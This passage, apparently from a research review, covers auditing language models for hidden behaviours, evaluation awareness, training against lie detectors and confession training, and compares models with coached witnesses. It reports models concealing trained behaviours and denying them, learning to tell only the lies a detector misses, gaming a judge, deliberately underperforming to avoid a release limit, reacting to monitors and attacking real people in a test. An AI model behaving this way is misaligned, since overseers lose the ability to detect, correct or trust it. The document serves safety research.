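The researchers next built an investigator, an AI agent that questions a model without human help. It holds conversations with the model, logs what it finds and follows up on anything suspicious. At the end it offers up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judges whether any is right. The investigator examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

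Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%.

The training changed how the models described themselves but did not stop the hidden behaviour, so models that almost never admitted it could still reveal it in conversation. A model that flatters everyone does so in nearly every reply, even if it denies this when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the investigator, using conversation alone, reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond.

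Ordinary chat worked much less well when a behaviour depended on the situation. An investigator who never raises foreign policy, for example, will not see a bias towards Russia, so a model with that bias can go unnoticed even if it is bad at lying.

The investigator's success also depended heavily on the model's training. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat, and the best beat it by no more than 2.1 percentage points. Results on the easier models therefore account for much of the overall figure of 58.0%.

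The stronger training against confession made models harder to investigate even though the investigator did not depend on confessions. This may be because a model that learns to avoid admissions also learns to avoid hints that would have given the investigator a lead. If so, training a model to resist one kind of question can make other kinds less effective too.

The success rates may overstate or understate how well an investigator can find hidden behaviours. Ten guesses is generous, since a developer who received ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was right. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the figures do not show how often the investigator would accuse an ordinary model, and nobody can calculate a diagnostic ratio from them. On the other hand, the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best of late 2026, and a more capable model might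 ask better questions.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested two ordinary models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The three saboteurs were not trained to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither ordinary model. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, and sabotage may be easier to recognise than a slight bias. But the result fits the view that concealment is a large part of what makes an audit difficult.

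### Finding a behaviour without asking about it

The most useful tools worked without asking the model to describe itself. One had the model continue plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Another had it write the user's side of a conversation. For both, a second model produced up to 100 varied starting points at a time, so the investigator did not have to think of them all.

The second tool worked especially well on a behaviour called Contextual Optimism. A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. If an investigator shows it a weak essay without mentioning Anthropic, it criticises the essay as any other model would. Asking the model whether it has favourites doesn't reveal the behaviour either, because it has been trained to deny it.

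The investigator instead had the model write messages that a user might send. Because the model's training had included many conversations with people from Anthropic, it tended to invent users who worked there. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, one message began, "I am a researcher from Anthropic". When the investigator sent such messages back to the model as a user, the model replied with lavish praise. When the investigator posed as someone from elsewhere, the praise stopped. The investigator found the behaviour by comparing the two sets of replies, without the model admitting anything.

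With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both models had the milder training against confession. The investigator rarely succeeded with chat alone.

The method relies on traces left by implanting the behaviour. A model that came to favour certain people through ordinary training might invent such users less readily.

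### Tools that read the model's internals

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it produces text. Some tools partly translate these into words. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that researchers can label by topic. An activation oracle is another model, trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. Neither tool relies on what the model says about itself, so training the model not to confess might seem to matter less.

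In AuditBench, these tools helped with some models but did worse than the best questioning tools. The clearest success involved a model that argues against AI regulation when someone raises a specific law. In the document-trained version with the milder training, the investigator's results were:

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
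| Continuing plain text, with varied starting points | 15 |

Even on general prompts, the sparse autoencoder showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator used this as a lead and questioned the model on AI policy until the bias appeared, but still needed to see the behaviour to identify it. None of the tools that read a model's internals helped with Contextual Optimism.

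Part of the problem was the investigator, which sometimes ignored or misread good evidence from its tools. One tool let it have a model continue plain text, but when it had to write the starting text itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. When investigating the model that grows more excitable, it was sometimes given summaries that described exactly this behaviour, but took it for an ordinary wish to please.

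The researchers also tried to make models more honest by adjusting their activations in a direction associated with honest answers, but this could make the investigator less successful. On document-trained models with the milder training, its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than with chat alone, because the investigator spent time following up false admissions.

### How far the results apply to other models

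The researchers implanted each behaviour on purpose, with training aimed at that behaviour alone. Earlier research found that such narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. A tendency that arose gradually during a developer's normal training might be more spread out and harder to find, so in this respect AuditBench may make audits look easier than they are.

Llama 3.3 70B is also less capable than the leading models of 2026. The researchers trained an even smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, in the same way, and it too showed the behaviours clearly and rarely confessed to them, but they used only Llama in their main comparison of tools. A more capable model might hide a behaviour better, for instance by detecting that an investigator had begun to compare the replies it gives different users.

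Models can also falsely deny what they have done when researchers have not trained them to do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI gave hacking tasks to five leading models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The result does not show why they denied it.

A model can also answer a question correctly and then act against the answer. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, against real people unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm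 real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 about harm would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what it would do, even though its answer was correct. Better questions about its beliefs would therefore not have solved this.

### Recognising a test

Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a more recent model, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

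Other models reacted to being watched. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the AISI findings, concludes that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

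*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model with perfect invariance could recognise every test without making any of them less useful. The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs, or even that it decided it was in a test.

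Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked a specific choice to its treating the situation as a test. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

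Recognising a test is different from having trained on it. If a developer has trained a flattering model to answer "No" when someone asks whether it flatters people, it may give a real customer the same answer without recognising that the question was used in a test. A model that recognises tests may never have seen the questions. It can work out from an implausible name or an unusually convenient temptation that the situation is artificial, then stop flattering until the test is over.

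Each problem needs a different remedy. New questions can help when a model has learned set answers, although the AuditBench models also denied their behaviours on held-out questions. When a model recognises tests, new questions won't help if they still look like a test, so developers need more realistic situations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which updates a tool that audits models through invented scenarios, added ways to make those scenarios more realistic. Realism alone will not make a model admit something it has learned to deny everywhere. A model could also have both problems, if training on many test questions taught it what tests look like.

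Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thinks the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of a simulation, and a model that wrongly believes nobody can get hurt is dangerous. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a simulation, because it may behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it.

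## When training against a lie detector makes a model honest, and how far witnesses are a guide

A lie detector, which reads a model's internal activity, might help where direct questions fail. A developer could train the model against the detector by rewarding answers that pass and penalising those that don't. This might make the model honest, or the model might learn to tell lies the detector misses, leaving the developer with a dishonest model and a useless detector. Experiments since 2025 have produced both outcomes.

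### A detector that influences the rewards

Developers often train chatbots on which answers people prefer. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that people sometimes prefer untrue answers, and that models learn to give them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the first large study of whether a lie detector can correct this.

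The researchers built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a true answer and a deceptive one. In one example, records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Because each example includes the facts, the researchers always knew which answer was the lie.

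The researchers trained a detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label most of the rest. They imagined cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it, and expensive reviewers, who check every answer the detector flags. In place of real reviewers, they gave a score of 2 to a lie the detector missed, 1 to the truth and -1 to a lie it caught.

### When lying pays

Suppose the detector catches a lie with probability p. A lie scores -1 if caught and 2 if not, so its average score is 2(1 - p) - p, or 2 - 3p. The truth always scores 1. Lying therefore scores higher on average than telling the truth only if 2 - 3p is more than 1, so p must be below one third.

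By this calculation, even a mediocre detector should make honesty the better choice. If it catches 80% of lies, a lie scores -0.4 on average.

In the actual training, the researchers used the scores less directly, converting them into the probability that a reviewer would prefer one answer to the other. An undetected lie was preferred to the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the rate was 5% according to the paper, although the paper's formula gives about 12%. The difference hardly changes the detection rate at which lies and truths win equally often, which is about 34% using the 5% figure and 38% using the 12% figure.

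The more serious problem is that a model can learn to tell only the lies the detector misses. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of lie, and the detector always catches eight and always misses two. A model that lies at random averages -0.4. A model that tells only the two missed kinds scores 2 every time, twice what it would score for telling the truth. The detector catches none of this model's lies, even though it still catches 80% of the lies in the dataset.

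To find the lies that the detector misses, a model has to try different answers and learn which ones score well. GRPO, one of the two training methods that Cundy and Gleave compared, allows this. The model writes eight answers to each question, and a second model, trained to predict reviewers' preferences, scores them. With the other method, DPO, the model explores much less because it learns only from pairs of answers that already exist.

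### What the trained models did

Cundy and Gleave give detailed results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. The average scores below come from the formula 2 - 3p.

| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the detector caught | Average score for a lie | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (explores) | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO (explores) | 95% | -0.85 | 8% |
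| DPO (existing answers) | 82% | -0.46 | 15% |

With the weakest of these detectors, an average lie scored much less than the truth, yet the model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all those lies passed the detector. Models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. The original model had lied in about 22% of its answers, so DPO mostly avoided making the model less honest.

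Training can therefore ruin a useful detector. At one strict setting, the detector passed 99.9% of true answers and about 32% of lies, a diagnostic ratio of about 3. If a model learns to tell only lies that pass, the ratio falls to about 1. But some evidence of lying may survive. The 93% model's lies mostly scored just below the detector's cut-off, but many still looked more suspicious than true answers. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

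An accurate detector may have worked because it missed too few lies for the scoring model to learn from. A detector that catches 95% of lies misses about 2,900 of the 58,500 examples used for the main training, while one that catches 57% misses about 25,000. With few examples, the scoring model is less able to learn what the missed lies have in common and tends to mark down lies in general. When the researchers gave the scoring model more exact information about the scores, the detector had to be more accurate before the trained model became honest. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn the pattern, although detectors also work better on them.

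Honesty also depended on how far the training let the model drift from its starting point. GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which in this study was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one almost eliminated lying. A strong penalty works only if the developer has an honest model to start from. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this approach is practical for the largest models, because developers are using weaker and weaker penalties.

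In a cheaper version of the scheme, the researchers penalised every flagged answer without reviewing it. This would avoid about 48,600 reviews in a typical run, but it also penalises true answers that the detector wrongly flags. In early results, lying increased again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, perhaps because it then raised more false alarms.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes a way to check, before training starts, whether a reward will teach a model to bluff by making claims it cannot support. The experiments used small models on computer code, school mathematics and an artificial task, so nobody yet knows whether the method works for larger models or more open-ended questions.

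### Are detectors accurate enough?

Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. That rate is easier to reach when the lies resemble those in the detector's training data. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving re-examined an earlier detector whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney, Africa and Irving corrected an apparent error in how the code set the cut-off, the detector caught 73% of lies.

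Cooney and colleagues at AISI then tested several detectors on models that had learned to conceal a behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance and corresponds to a diagnostic ratio of 1. Three detectors typically scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers instructed models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on 13 models trained to lie. A tool that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

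Nobody had trained these 13 models against the detectors, so such training might lower the scores further. As Anthropic points out, a lie detector judges only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false.

### Updating the detector during training

Cundy and Gleave kept the detector fixed while the model learned. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen kept updating the detector during training. They also used the detector's score directly as the training signal instead of using it to label examples.

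In experiments on harmful requests, models soon learned to evade a fixed detector while still behaving badly. Updating the detector after each training step reduced the bad behaviour itself. The researchers then used updated detectors to train the downloadable model Qwen3-14B to be honest. On 100 questions that pressured it to contradict its beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of detector. For each model, the researchers reported the highest-scoring version that kept at least 95% of its general ability, which may make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

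Lies also remained detectable. A new detector, trained from scratch on the finished model, separated honest from dishonest examples almost as well as one trained on the original. This is evidence against the view that developers should never train on a model's internal activity because that will make the activity unreadable. But the new detector's test examples came from the same source as its training examples, and the experiment used one fairly small model. A more capable model under stronger training might still learn to evade an updated detector.

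### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

Developers can reward a model for admitting what it did wrong instead of punishing the lies they catch. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model can admit to cheating without losing the reward it got by cheating.

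Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it broke them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its faults.

OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge became worse at spotting these failures as training continued. Yet the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

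Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with another incentive calculation. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but honesty earns more if the judge accepts an honest admission more often than that. Admitting a deliberate trick should be easy, since the model can show exactly how it worked.

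The argument is weaker for faults that a judge would not think to look for. A model might earn a good score by admitting several small faults and leaving out a serious one. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer developers' questions honestly in its confession without revealing what they didn't know to ask about.

They also found that after training, a model that had behaved badly was more likely to confess plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Results got worse on a test in which a model could avoid a limit on its release by deliberately scoring badly. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid the limit.

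OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. That is reassuring, but it makes the gains harder to interpret, because if the model seldom tried to lie in its confessions, training may mainly have made it more thorough.

A test in which the model does lie can separate these possibilities better. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the model learned to say truthfully which it had given. The researchers then gave it tasks with an objective they told it to keep secret. In one, it had to book flights for visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, whose flights were far more expensive.

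Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards it nearly always admitted to one when it had one, and confessed at most 1% of the time when it had none. If a denial counts as passing the test, the diagnostic ratio rose from 1 to more than 20. The training made the model easier to question, but it still pursued the secret objectives about as often as before.

This was easier than getting a confession from the AuditBench models, because GPT-4.1 could repeat its secret objective from its written instructions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples not designed to teach honesty, also led to high honesty scores in its experiments. Researchers therefore need to compare honesty training with ordinary training before crediting it with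 the whole improvement.

### How models resemble prepared witnesses

Research on witnesses is a good guide to what can go wrong when developers train a model against their own tests, though it doesn't reliably predict how large the effect will be. Developers also have some remedies that courts lack.

Practice carries over to new questions for both witnesses and models. Children who practised on one set of challenges also resisted different ones, and the AuditBench models denied their behaviours on held-out questions. Which habits carry over depends on what the training rewards, and honest habits can carry over too. After GPT-4.1 was trained to admit wrong answers in a school quiz, it also admitted to having a secret objective.

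A test can also lose its value when those being tested prepare for it. Cundy and Gleave cite Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Observers could use witnesses' confidence to help judge who was accurate until a prosecutor briefed the witnesses. Developers could likewise use a detector's score to help identify lies until a model learned which lies scored well. One exception was a model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies, which became mostly honest because telling the truth was the easiest way to do well. Similarly, if the other side has enough documents to check a witness's account, the witness might find it easier to give an accurate account than to prepare a false one.

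### How models differ from witnesses

A model gets far more practice than a witness. Anna might rehearse ten questions several times with a lawyer, who can only guess what a jury will believe. The GRPO training ran for 150,000 attempts, each with a score that reflected the detector's judgments. A model can therefore find weaknesses in a test that nobody knew about, whereas a witness mostly prepares for those someone has predicted.

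Anna also has a memory of the evening, which rehearsal could distort, but a model trained to deny a behaviour may have nothing comparable. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green, which might come to believe this or might produce the words automatically without believing anything about the sky. They studied seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

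It is hard to check whether training against a lie detector has made a model honest. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models trained to lie will often admit it when asked. Researchers can train the models not to admit it, but then lose the clearest evidence that the models know the truth. Courts can usually divide witnesses who give false accounts into liars and those who are mistaken, but some models that give false answers may be neither.

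Models may also lack a liar's consistent purpose. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually had nearly the same later effects as training them on true reasoning, and even training on statements that contradicted the models' knowledge made them only slightly more dishonest about unrelated things. One deliberate lie from Anna is a reason to doubt the rest of her account, but it is less safe to draw the same inference about a model.

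A developer can save a copy of a model before training and compare its answers with those of the trained version, but nobody can go back and question Anna as she was before she prepared. Repeated questions can also make Anna surer of a mistake, whereas a fresh copy of a model keeps nothing from earlier conversations. Li and colleagues repeated their questions ten times and counted a detail of the secret objective only if it came up at least half the time. But the copies all have the same training, so a hundred matching denials from them are weaker evidence than the same denials from a hundred independent witnesses.

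A developer can also look inside the model, while a jury has only Anna's words and manner. This helps when a newly trained detector can still find lies, as it could in the Qwen3 experiment. It helps much less with models on which detectors do little better than chance.

Records of training can be far more complete than records of coaching. In *R v FGD*, the judges had the chatbot's suggested answers but not what the complainant had typed. A developer can keep every training example and the score it received. But even a full record doesn't show what the model learned. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, GRPO and DPO started from the same labelled answers, yet GRPO often produced models that lied in most of their answers and DPO did not.

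The last difference is that the lawyer who prepares Anna does not cross-examine her in court, whereas an AI developer often trains the model, chooses the questions and judges the answers. The developer usually wants to release the model, so it may not look hard for failures. Even a careful developer may accidentally train on something close to the test.

Developers can partly separate the two roles. Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring that plays no part in training, and an outside body could hold a detector or a set of questions that the developer never sees. This resembles the English rule that whoever trains a witness should know nothing about the facts of the case. But if the developer adjusts the training every time the model fails the outside test, and keeps whichever version passes, the model is in effect training against that test too.
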